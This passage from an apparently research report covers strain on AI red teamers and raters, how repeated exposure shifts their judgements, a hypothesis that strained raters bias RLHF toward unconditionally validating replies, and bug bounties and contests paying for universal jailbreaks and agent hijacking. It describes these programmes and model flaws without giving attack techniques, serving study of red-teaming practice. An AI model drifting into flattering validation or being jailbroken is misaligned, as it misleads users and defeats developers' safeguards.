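Opt-outs may make hateful content look milder in the ratings than it is, if the raters who accept it are mostly those it bothers least. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. A developer could check for this bias by having raters who usually opt out score a few mild examples, then comparing their scores with those of raters who accept hateful content.

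### Exposure limits and rotation

In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people who worked with harmful content for longer at a stretch slept worse, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation with total weekly hours was slightly weaker, at 0.36. These correlations don't prove that exposure caused the poor sleep, but Spence and DeMarco also found higher distress among moderators with daily exposure. Regular breaks and some days without disturbing material are therefore a reasonable first step.

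Strict time limits can interrupt slow attacks. Participants in the Korean study spent about 11 minutes on each attempt. Their conversations averaged about seven exchanges, and the longest reached 26. A tester who has to stop after 20 minutes may abandon a promising conversation or avoid starting one. Saving the conversation so that the tester can continue after a break, or hand it to a colleague, would solve much of this problem.

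A limit on exposure also has to fit how workers are paid. A freelancer paid a fixed price per task loses income with every break and may make up the hours on another platform. TaskUs paid its moderators for time spent in resilience sessions, and attendance was 80% to 90%.

Rotation moves people between topics or kinds of work. Pendse and colleagues take the idea from advice to social workers, for whom a varied caseload may prevent compassion fatigue, and Spence and DeMarco also recommend it for moderators. Neither tested its effect. Its main drawback is lost expertise. Kim and colleagues found that most participants struggled until their first successful attack and then improved quickly, so a tester who changes topic every week may spend much of the time relearning. Alternating a difficult topic with ordinary work, such as conventional security testing, is probably better than alternating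 it with another difficult topic, because the tester keeps the specialist knowledge and still gets some relief.

### Blurred and grey images

Some companies let moderators blur images or remove their colour, hoping that less vivid images will do less harm. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues tested this in two studies on Mechanical Turk, reported in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (2026). In the first, they randomly assigned 309 people to see the same 32 images blurred, in greyscale or unchanged. Most of the images were disturbing, including dead bodies, torture and animal abuse. Participants decided whether each image broke rules modelled on Facebook's.

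The researchers measured mood and anxiety before and after the task. They then asked participants to read science articles for five minutes and press a key whenever one of the images came to mind uninvited. Mood and anxiety worsened by similar amounts in all three groups, and neither blurring nor greying reduced the number of intrusive memories.

In the second study, 365 people chose their own format, as moderators can at Facebook. Seventy per cent chose unchanged images, and half of them said they wanted to judge accurately. Those who chose blurred or grey images did no better on mood, anxiety or the number of intrusive memories, and they found their memories somewhat more distressing. This may be because more sensitive people chose the modified images.

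Even so, two-thirds of the people who chose grey said it had made the images less upsetting. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which workers rate their own protective tools. For instance, workers with long unbroken exposure told Zhang and colleagues that blurring was particularly useful, but a tool can feel useful without reducing the harm.

One possible explanation is that people imagine what they can't see. Participants who saw blurred images reported trying hard to imagine the missing details. But Lewitzka and colleagues had no way to measure whether this cancelled out a benefit of blurring.

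The researchers also counted how many of 14 clear violations each person identified.

| Image format | Violations found, format assigned at random | Violations found, format chosen by participant |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.56 of 14 | 13.65 of 14 |
| Blurred | 13.45 of 14 | 13.63 of 14 |
| Grey | 13.43 of 14 | 13.56 of 14 |

Blurring could still impair detection despite these scores. In the first study, Lewitzka and colleagues excluded 15 people who missed more than three clear violations and 40 who misjudged a harmless or ambiguous image, so they would have removed anyone whom the blur badly confused. They also replaced images that people couldn't identify when blurred, or adjusted the blur until people could. Ten images that people disagreed about, such as a knife at someone's neck with no visible wound, didn't count towards the score. No participant had to decide within 30 seconds,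 as moderators often do.

A red teamer who tests an image generator often looks for flaws less obvious than a dead body, such as a bruise, a small extremist symbol or a face that looks under 18. Blur could hide all of these, and greying could hide the bruise. The near-perfect scores on 14 obvious violations therefore do little to predict how many such flaws a tester would miss.

Two earlier studies summarised by Lewitzka and colleagues leave open the possibility that better ways of altering images could help moderators. In one, professional moderators worked with unchanged images for two weeks and then with modified ones for two weeks. Positive mood rose with grey images and fell with blurred ones, which the moderators found frustrating. Negative mood didn't change in either case. Because every moderator saw the unchanged images first, the improvement might have come from expecting the grey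 images to help. In the other study, mock moderators who could adjust the blur on each image with a slider ended in a better mood than those who saw unblurred images.

Testers may also miss less with an adjustable blur, because they can reveal the part of the image that matters. The 2026 experiment didn't test this option. Most of its participants had no experience as moderators, and they saw fairly mild images for a short time. The experiment is good evidence against relying on a fixed blur or grey filter as the main protection, but weaker evidence about experienced workers with better controls. Blurring is little use for chatbot text, because a rater has to read it to judge it.

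### Counselling and peer support

In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their company's wellbeing service had less secondary trauma than those who didn't, but not less general distress. The researchers' earlier work found no benefit on either measure. These comparisons could hide a benefit, because people who feel worse have more reason to seek help, or exaggerate one, if people who are coping well find it easier to attend. About 60% of respondents said the service made them feel valued or heard.

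Workers may not speak honestly when using such a service unless they trust that it is confidential. Nearly a third of the moderators were at least somewhat concerned that what they said would not stay private, and those moderators had higher distress and more secondary trauma. A counsellor from an outside organisation who reports nothing about individuals to the employer would address part of this worry.

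Employers shouldn't take low use of counselling as a sign that workers are fine. Gillespie and colleagues criticise event organisers who treated red teaming as safe because nobody had visited the on-call therapists. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, all nine red teamers had access to professional support, but only five had used it. One interviewee called the sessions a waste because the rules didn't allow discussion of problems outside work.

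Talking to colleagues may help more. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey in which moderators who did so had less distress, though people in good mental health may also find it easier to talk. One red teamer told Zhang and colleagues that group therapy was valuable because the others were having similar experiences. Non-disclosure agreements can make this harder. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teamers may still be free to discuss how the work felt, even if they can't discuss what they found, but a contractor would need the company to confirm this in writing.

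Peer support leads people to find slightly fewer problems if it makes their judgements less independent. Raters who discuss a disturbing answer before scoring it may settle on one view, and red teamers who swap tactics may all try the same attacks. Holding the conversation after everyone has recorded their findings avoids most of this loss of independence. It can also bring out findings that someone had thought too trivial to report.

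Actors use a practice called de-roling to separate themselves from a character after a performance. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teamers could similarly use a different username or chat program for attacks and debrief with others afterwards. These steps take little time or money and are unlikely to impair testing, but nobody has shown that they protect red teamers.

Some red teamers get a similar distance by running prepared prompts. One told Zhang and colleagues that it was reassuring to think, "I didn't come up with this." But this method reduces detection much more, because someone who only runs a fixed list can't follow up an unexpected reply or invent an attack that isn't on it. Prepared prompts are therefore better for repeating known attacks than for finding new ones.

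### Automation

Whether automating attacks or reviews protects the remaining workers depends on how the company uses the time it saves. For example, a reviewer might read 200 transcripts a day, ten of them disturbing. If software removes enough of the harmless ones that half of the rest are disturbing, a reviewer who must still read 200 a day will read 100 disturbing ones. If the company lowers the number to 20, the reviewer still reads ten disturbing ones a day but has ten times as long for each transcript.

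Pendse and colleagues expect automation to leave people with more extreme material, because the software will be weakest on content that its training data lacked. Gillespie and colleagues add that automation can make the remaining workers less visible and divert money from their support. Neither group has measured these effects, but a company could by tracking how many disturbing items each person sees before and after it introduces the software.

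Automated filtering can also make reviewers miss harmful transcripts, because they never see the ones the software wrongly discards as harmless. Reviewers can estimate how often this happens by reading a small random sample of the discarded transcripts, most of which will be harmless.

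## How strain and repeated exposure change judgements

Raters who suffer no lasting harm may still judge differently after weeks of reading false, hateful or violent material. The strongest causal evidence concerns false claims. People tend to find a statement more believable if they have seen it before (the illusory truth effect), and moderators may see the same rumour many times.

### Two experiments with working moderators

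Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested moderators at TaskUs, the outsourcing company that ran the resilience programme. In the first experiment, 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, took part during their shifts. They rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false. After filling in some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones on a six-point scale.

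The moderators rated repeated headlines 0.10 points more accurate than new ones (95% interval 0.04 to 0.15). They put 48.5% of repeated headlines in the "true" half of the scale, compared with 45.3% of new ones. Lin and colleagues describe this 3.2 percentage-point gap as a 7.1% increase, relative to the share for new headlines. Repetition raised the ratings of true and false headlines by about the same amount. The moderators could still tell true from false as well as before, but they were more willing to accept familiar headlines.

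Lin and colleagues then tested a remedy, first on the general public in both countries and then on 239 other TaskUs moderators. At the first viewing, they randomly assigned people to rate either how interesting or how accurate the headlines were. The table shows the results for false headlines, in points on the six-point scale, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Participants | Gain from repetition after rating interest | Change in that gain after rating accuracy instead |
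|---|---|---|
| 997 people in India | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.17) | −0.14 (−0.22 to −0.07) |
| 1,184 people in the Philippines | 0.12 (0.08 to 0.15) | −0.16 (−0.22 to −0.11) |
| 239 moderators | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.18) | −0.15 (−0.28 to −0.02) |

Judging accuracy first removed the effect in all three groups, although the wide interval for moderators means the benefit could be very small.

Four of the eight authors worked for TaskUs and one for Google, and TaskUs recruited the moderators. A moderation company has an interest in finding that a cheap prompt solves the problem, but less interest in publishing evidence that its staff are susceptible. The researchers preregistered their main analyses and published their data and code, which limits how much any such interest could have affected the results.

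Dropouts are a bigger concern. Fifty of the 289 moderators who started the second experiment didn't finish, and the survey software didn't record which group they were in. The comparison would be unfair if, for example, careless people were more likely to drop out of the accuracy group. Lin and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because they got similar results with members of the public, whose dropout rates didn't differ between groups.

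The moderators who judged accuracy first also used the same six-point scale twice, so some may have remembered their first answer and repeated it. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, had used different scales to prevent this. In their two experiments, with 575 people in total, repetition raised belief among people who had first rated interest but not among those who had first rated truthfulness. In the first experiment, though, the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

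### How large the effect is, and when the remedy fails

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised belief by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The uncorrected figure was 0.57, according to their *Supplementary Information to Systematic review and meta-Analysis*. The effect was smaller for news headlines, at 0.17. It was 0.10 when people judged truth at the first viewing, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task instead.

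The protection from judging a claim's truth first seems to fade after about two days, so a rater who checks a claim on Monday might find it more believable on Thursday than if they had never seen it. Calvillo and Smelter also describe earlier experiments in which judging truth first helped only people who knew enough to recognise the false statement, so it may do little for raters who work outside their expertise.

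No study has tested the effect in people who rate chatbots, but they could easily experience it. A model may make the same mistake in many answers, and a rater who compares those answers for style could read the false claim dozens of times before anyone asks whether it is true. A developer can reduce the risk by putting the accuracy question first on the form.

Telling raters after the first viewing which claims were false may work better. In seven estimates from studies that gave this feedback, people found repeated claims 0.90 standard deviations less believable than new ones. Ye and colleagues found no reliable benefit from simply labelling claims as false, or from a general warning that some of the material might be untrue.

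### Hateful and violent material

Repeated exposure to hateful or violent material could make raters less likely to label something harmful, leaving too few harmful labels in a dataset, or more likely to, leaving too many. No study reviewed here has tracked professional raters' labels over months of such work, and shorter studies of the public offer evidence for both effects.

In *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018) concluded from two national surveys, of 1,007 and 682 people, and an experiment that frequent exposure makes people less sensitive to hate speech and more prejudiced against its targets. The surveys can't rule out that prejudiced people encounter more hate speech because of where they spend time, and the experiment had only 76 participants. According to *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms*,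 later findings suggest that exercises designed to increase empathy can restore this sensitivity.

*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 55 studies. In experiments, exposure to hate worsened attitudes towards the targeted groups by about 0.41 standard deviations, with an interval from almost zero to 0.82, but it did not increase support for the hateful content itself. A rater could therefore come to think less of a group while still recognising an attack on it.

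The study closest to rating work is *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, by Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025). They asked 2,622 people in Germany and the United States to act as moderators and each judge eight invented posts. Participants rated the second to eighth posts as less hateful than the first, but were more willing to delete them. Those who saw the posts before answering questions about free speech were about eight percentage points less likely to support the right to express deeply offensive opinions.

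The drop in hatefulness ratings may partly come from comparison, since someone judging a first post doesn't yet know how bad the others will be. Ratings also fell by two or three points out of 100 when the introductory instructions mentioned either planned government regulation or campaigns for free speech. A developer who rewrites the guidelines halfway through a project could therefore mistake the effect of the new wording for the effect of exposure.

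Research on film violence also distinguishes between what people feel and what they allow. In *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies*, researchers showed short scenes to 1,000 American parents and asked them the youngest suitable age for each film. The average age for violent films fell from 16.9 to 13.9 as the parents saw more clips. The researchers suggest that the film industry's own raters may become more accepting in the same way.

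A later experiment found that parents can become more permissive without becoming less upset. In *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies*, Romer, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) showed 610 parents four clips of gun violence, with the blood and suffering edited out. Parents became more upset with each clip. Yet those who saw characters shoot for a good reason, such as self-defence, increasingly thought the violence was justified and became more willing to let their child watch. If raters react in the same way, the fact that they are still upset does not show that their standards have stayed the same.

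These results are compatible if a person's perception of harm and their threshold for acting on it can change separately. Suppose a rater scores harmful replies from 0 to 100 and reports those that score at least 50. Suppose also that the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 15.

| Effect of exposure | Average score | Reporting threshold | Harmful replies reported |
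|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 50 | 75% |
| Replies seem less harmful | 55 | 50 | 63% |
| Replies seem less harmful, but the rater tolerates less | 55 | 40 | 84% |

The rater in the last row would seem to have become more lenient if the dataset recorded only scores, and less lenient if it recorded only reports. Asking for both would let a developer see which has changed.

To measure drift in raters' judgements, a developer could give experienced raters and newcomers the same new items and compare their scores. Reusing the same test items every month is a poor method because familiarity can change the answers. Raters who stay in the job may have differed from newcomers from the start, so it also helps to have their scores from their first weeks.

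### The rater-state hypothesis

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that strain also affects which of two responses a rater prefers. They use "state" to mean a rater's mood, attention and control over emotions during the work, as opposed to lasting traits such as beliefs or cultural background. Their paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no new data from raters.

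Strained raters will probably favour replies that comfort the user immediately, validate the user's feelings unconditionally, and put off practical advice. This is because people use their own feelings as evidence about whatever they are judging, and because distress makes them look for closeness and safety. A rater worn down by violent material might therefore choose the reply they would want to receive themselves.

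The strain could come from other work, if a vendor moves people between labelling harmful content and comparing chatbot replies, or from the comparisons themselves, when users write about abuse or suicide. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from moderation and safety labelling, and that none of it shows an effect on preference labels.

### From strained raters to a model's replies

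As with the shared habits of hurried raters, collecting more labels would not remove this bias. Suppose an unstrained rater prefers a comforting reply to a practical one with probability p, and strain raises this probability by δ. If strained raters produce a share f of the labels, the average probability is

(1 − f) × p + f × (p + δ) = p + fδ.

In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, so fδ is 0.03 and an even choice between the two replies becomes 53 to 47. A developer could measure that 53% to within about one percentage point with 10,000 independent labels, or about a tenth of a point with a million, but the estimate would still be three points too high. If raters' errors are correlated, the estimate becomes less precise, but the average shift stays the same.

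A reward model that fits these labels exactly gives the comforting reply a higher score, by

ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12.

In theory, fully optimized RLHF then multiplies the odds of the comforting reply over the practical one by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The next table shows the effect on two replies that were equally likely at the start.

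| Penalty strength λ | Odds multiplied by | Share of comforting replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

When the penalty λ is 1, the model reproduces the raters' 53% exactly. A weaker penalty exaggerates the raters' bias, so one too small to notice in the labels could become obvious in the model's replies.

The bias has much less effect when raters have a clear preference. If unstrained raters choose the practical reply 60% of the time and λ is 0.1, the same three-point shift raises the share of comforting replies from 1.7% to 5.6%. Real training may also stop well short of the theoretical optimum, and a reward model that has to fit many comparisons won't match each one exactly.

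All these figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured f or δ among preference raters, or shown such a shift in the data behind any deployed model. An average shift of three points is plausible, since a single earlier viewing shifted the TaskUs moderators' judgements by about as much. But that shift came from repetition and concerned judgements of truth, so it is weak evidence of how strain affects preferences.

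The direction of the shift is also uncertain. A tired rater might find effusive comfort irritating and choose the shorter, more practical reply, which would make δ negative. If strain pushes raters in opposite directions, their shifts will partly cancel out.

### Rival explanations and tests

A chatbot can be unusually comforting for reasons unrelated to strain on its raters. Its developer may have wanted it to be emotionally engaging, or may have changed its manner through later training or standing instructions. Features such as a voice can make replies feel warmer, and users may see emotion that isn't there. Raters also tend to prefer replies that agree with the user's opinions, and strain isn't necessary to explain that bias.

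Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions and compare most of them with what they would expect if training had simply made a model warmer on every topic.

| Prediction | Main difficulty in testing it |
|---|---|
| The longer raters are exposed to disturbing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation | Only developers and vendors have the records, and the mix of tasks may change over the same period |
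| Models show the comforting style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on factual questions | A developer may have designed the model to comfort distressed users |
| Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts | Developers rarely publish those conditions, and the models differ in other ways |
| On prompts about distress, affected models offer much more validation than advice or referrals | Deliberate design could have the same effect |
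| On borderline prompts, such as hints of suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support more often than a stock refusal | Safety policies also determine when a model refuses |

The first prediction is the most informative because it concerns the raters themselves. Evidence for the other four would show that a model behaves as the hypothesis predicts, but not why. Stable preferences over time, after allowing for changes in topics, guidelines and model versions, would count against the hypothesis.

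The planned pilot study wouldn't settle the question either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose to give 200 prompts to three successive training stages of Tulu 3 8B, a publicly available model, and collect five replies to each. One of their measures is

(validating sentences + 1) / (sentences that redirect the user to advice or help + 1).

A reply with four validating sentences and one suggesting a helpline would score 2.5. Another model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for Tulu's training, so differences between the stages can't show how strain affects human raters. The pilot is meant to check whether the measures work, but it could also show whether a comforting style passes from one model to another through AI-generated ratings.

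Researchers could test the hypothesis more directly by randomly assigning raters to read either disturbing or neutral transcripts, then having everyone compare the same pairs of replies. If each rater judged one pair, about 170 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 65% in the share choosing one of the replies. Detecting a shift to 53% would take more than 4,000 per group.

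Such an experiment would deliberately distress people, so it would need ethical review. A vendor that already gives tasks in random order could avoid the extra exposure by comparing judgements made just after a disturbing task with judgements of the same pairs made after an ordinary one. This comparison would reveal only short-lived effects. To study months of strain, the vendor would have to record what each rater had seen and, ideally, randomly assign people to different amounts of disturbing work within limits it already considers safe.

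## Bounties and prizes for finding flaws

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of qualifying flaws, while a contest offers prizes for a limited period. Either can attract far more people than a company could hire, but those people will mostly look for whatever the rules reward.

### The rules an organiser has to set

An organiser must first decide which flaws qualify. Software companies usually pay for coding mistakes that an engineer can fix, but many failures of AI models aren't like that. When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it excluded safety problems with its models because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. The May 2026 rules of Anthropic's public security bounty exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false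 statements that a model presents as fact). Anthropic asks people to report these problems by email and doesn't mention a reward.

Paying for jailbreaks was still unusual in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers. Only Anthropic offered money for universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions. Google paid for some attacks on its models but excluded jailbreaks, and Meta paid only for privacy and security flaws. OpenAI had given safety researchers early access to models without announcing any payment. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI offered nothing.

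The organiser then sets the size of the reward and decides whether to pay only the first finder. Anthropic's security bounty pays the first person to report a given flaw, and pays only once for several flaws with the same cause, which stops people from splitting one discovery into many claims. A stricter version pays only the first person to find any flaw of the right kind. The April 2026 rules for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for "the first true universal jailbreak". Anyone who later found a different one was not guaranteed a reward, although OpenAI would have needed to fix both.

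Reproducibility rules require that the flaw appear again when a reviewer repeats the steps. A bounty or prize may be open to anyone or only to approved applicants. Anthropic (2025) made one jailbreak bounty invite-only so that it could give participants timely feedback.

The company that pays the bounty usually decides whether a report qualifies. Anthropic's security rules, for example, give it sole discretion over whether a vulnerability exists. A company in this position is judging reports that could cost it money and embarrass it, but it also has a reason to be fair, because bounty hunters can take their skills elsewhere.

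### What a hunter can expect to earn

A hunter who works for money will compare the average hourly return from different flaws:

chance of a reward × size of the reward / hours of work.

Suppose a tester who spends 100 hours on a universal jailbreak has a 1% chance of winning $25,000. The expected pay is $2.50 an hour. If the same tester has a 50% chance of earning $250 for two hours spent on a minor flaw, the expected pay is $62.50 an hour. Doubling the top prize to $50,000 raises the expected pay for the jailbreak to only $5 an hour. To match the minor flaw, the company would have to offer $625,000, or the tester would need a 25% chance of winning the original $25,000.

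These odds are invented, and the average does not show the risk. Ninety-nine times in a hundred, the tester would work for two and a half weeks and earn nothing. Someone with rent to pay may choose the minor flaw even when the average payout is the same.

Paying only the first finder reduces testers' return further. Suppose 20 testers each spend 100 hours and each have an independent 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. If the company pays $25,000 to everyone who succeeds, each tester earns $25 an hour on average. If it pays only the first, each earns about $11 an hour on average. The company's expected bill falls from $50,000 to about $22,000, but anyone who succeeds later has less reason to report what they found. Each tester's chance of being first also shrinks as more testers join.

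### Google's reward increase of July 2024

The best evidence on whether larger rewards lead to more findings comes from software security. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied Google's main bounty programme before and after it raised rewards in July 2024. All six researchers were affiliated with Google, which gave them access to internal records.

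Google sorts its systems into tiers by how much damage an attack could do. The top reward for Tier 0, where an attack could have global effects, rose from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for Tier 3 didn't change. Before this, the programme's rewards had stayed much the same since 2013.

Wang and colleagues analysed 957 distinct bugs that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024. For comparison, they used 367 bugs from two Google programmes whose reward tables had not changed, one for abuse of Google products and one for open-source software. They left out bugs linked to grants and special events, which could have drawn extra attention from the best bug hunters.

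They then calculated the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward. With an elasticity of 1, doubling the average reward would double the number of bugs. "High merit" in the table means Google's reviewers considered a report exceptionally good. The monthly figures for Tier 0 follow from the published changes in the number and share of bugs in that tier.

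| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

Tier 0 bugs became about ten times as common, while the comparison programmes had no significant change in any type of bug. The interval for the elasticity is wide because there were few Tier 0 bugs, about six in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after.

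Some of the extra effort probably came from time that would have gone to less valuable bugs. The share of bugs in Tier 2 fell by about half, which implies a drop from ten a month to seven. Google may be happy with that change, since its engineers also have to spend time on middling reports, but a company that wants broad coverage might not be.

The evidence that the rewards increased the total number of bugs reported is weaker. Google received an average of 12.9 more bugs a month after July 2024 (95% interval 3.9 to 22.0), but this increase could include growth that was already under way. Wang and colleagues therefore fitted separate trends before and after the change and estimated the jump between them. For all bugs, the jump was about ten a month (interval −8 to 28), so there may have been no jump. For Tier 0, it was 2.3 a month and unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence of a jump in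 high-merit reports was borderline.

Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024, and the publicity may have brought in reports. Cloud bugs had made up roughly 40% of the total before the split. When Wang and colleagues excluded cloud bugs, the number of Tier 0 and high-merit bugs still rose, but the total did not. A large grant that drew leading hunters away in December could have hidden a rise in the total.

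The elasticities are also rough because they depend on average payments, which can change without any change in policy. In the two comparison programmes, the average payment per bug rose by 76% although the reward tables stayed the same.

The number of newcomers each month barely changed after the increase. But a small group of them found unusually many bugs in their first six months, and newcomers accounted for much of the growth in the total. Veterans, meaning anyone who had submitted a report before the increase, accounted for much of the rise in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs.

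Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of bug hunter. Most people come across a bug while using Google's products and will report it if the payment makes writing it up worthwhile. Professionals choose their targets by what they pay, so veterans may always have been able to find Tier 0 bugs but had better-paid work to do. Some of the productive newcomers may have come from other companies' bounties, in which case Google gained partly at those companies' expense.

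These results fit the crowd-work experiments by Ho and colleagues, in which bonuses helped when extra effort improved the work. Finding a universal jailbreak also takes skill and many hours, so a larger reward could plausibly attract professionals to AI bounties too. But the Google study covers only flaws that already qualified for payment, and it covers a period before AI tools for finding bugs became common. It can't show what would happen if a company started to pay for reports of answers that are biased or cause harm gradually, which are harder to confirm and to fix.

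### OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would pay the public for reports of certain harms that don't count as security vulnerabilities (*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*). These include attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways to evade account bans. Ordinary jailbreaks don't qualify. The maximum payment is $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible problem reported with clear recommendations for fixing it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

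OpenAI pays for biology jailbreaks through a private programme. Its April rules required a single prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000. It did not repeat the April condition that only the first success counts, or say whether anyone had won. The April rules put every prompt, answer and finding under a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders can't tell how hard people tried or how close they came.

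OpenAI pays far more for conventional security flaws. In November it raised its maximum payout for one to $172,000, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The maximum consists of a base reward of up to $100,000 plus bonuses for well-documented reports and for loyalty. OpenAI also agreed to top up bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days, so that people who had reported promptly wouldn't lose out.

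Anthropic has raised its maximum reward for universal jailbreaks several times. The maximum was $15,000 in a new programme announced in August 2024 and $25,000 in May 2025. By June 2026 it was $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum. As with OpenAI's biology bounty, entrants need relevant experience and must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

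In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. It did not announce any payment for them.

| Bounty | Top reward | What qualifies | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | $172,000 with bonuses | Software vulnerabilities | Independent researchers |
| OpenAI, biology | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak | Approved applicants |
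| OpenAI, safety | $7,500 | Hijacked agents, leaks, evasion of account checks | The public |
| Anthropic, biology | $35,000 | A universal jailbreak | Approved applicants |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | None announced | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Security researchers |

OpenAI's top reward for security flaws is about 23 times the top reward in its public safety bounty, so someone who can find both kinds of flaw has a strong reason to look for security flaws. The difference may reflect the damage a serious breach could do, but it also means that a lack of reports is weaker evidence of safety than of security.

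### Open contests

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had new safeguards. To win, a participant had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges and about 3,700 hours of work over a week.

Two days after the start, Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed until the sixth day. Four entrants then did, and Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and that another's was a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000, including $25,000 it hadn't promised, which went to the two who missed the original prizes.

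Averaged over the participants' 3,700 hours of testing, $55,000 comes to about $15 an hour, the same as the median wage in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. But almost all participants earned nothing. The promised $30,000 alone would have averaged about $8 an hour, which made this a cheap way to buy testing, at least from people who enjoyed the challenge or wanted the recognition.

In Anthropic's previous bounty, 183 participants spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The difference doesn't show that an open contest finds more flaws, because the earlier system was a prototype that refused too many harmless requests, and participants had to get answers to ten questions instead of eight. Contest participants also got feedback from an automated grader, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

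The grader also made mistakes, and checking for them matters when a single decision can be worth $20,000. It refused to assess about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that a better grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions, and it regraded the work of two people who had stopped one level short.

Gray Swan, the company whose competitions supplied attacks for its automated tests, runs larger contests with several developers. The next table gives the organisers' published figures.

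| Contest | Participants | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, September to October 2024 | 631 | $40,000 |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | 339 | $55,000 for four winners |
| Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, results in May 2025 | Thousands | $171,800 for 161 winners |
| Gray Swan, prompt injection, results in March 2026 | 464 | Not stated with the results |
| Gray Swan, prompt injection, October to November 2026 | Not stated at launch | $300,000 |

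Winners in the 2025 contest with the UK institute got about $1,070 on average. Gray Swan gave prizes for overall performance, for the number of successful attacks, and for being the first to make a given model misbehave in a given way. It also rewarded newcomers for their first success and anyone who spotted a model refusing harmless requests. The top ten got fast-tracked job interviews. This variety gives more people a reason to stay after someone else has taken the lead, and it pays people to find unnecessary refusals, which a contest purely for jailbreaks would miss.

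Participants in the contest reported in March 2026 made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and succeeded at least once against each model. NIST, the US standards agency, considers such competitions a better way to measure how well defences will withstand real adversaries. Its AI centre helped to analyse the results.

Gray Swan's latest contest opened on 20 October 2026 with prize money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and new tasks came out each week until 2 November. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, the rules require a person to direct every AI agent, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent that is doing something it shouldn't. The public sees only models with safeguards. Some tests of models without safeguards take place in private, with vetted people who have signed non-disclosure agreements.

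Even an open contest doesn't attract everyone. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because testing AI agents takes more technical skill than testing chatbots did. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. To keep such people involved, Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates, and about 15,000 people remain in its online community. Legal conditions also exclude some testers. Another security company, CrowdStrike (2026), ran a $100,000 contest in September that was open only to adults and void in some jurisdictions.

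### Flaws that earn nothing

Every rule directs attention to some flaws and away from others.

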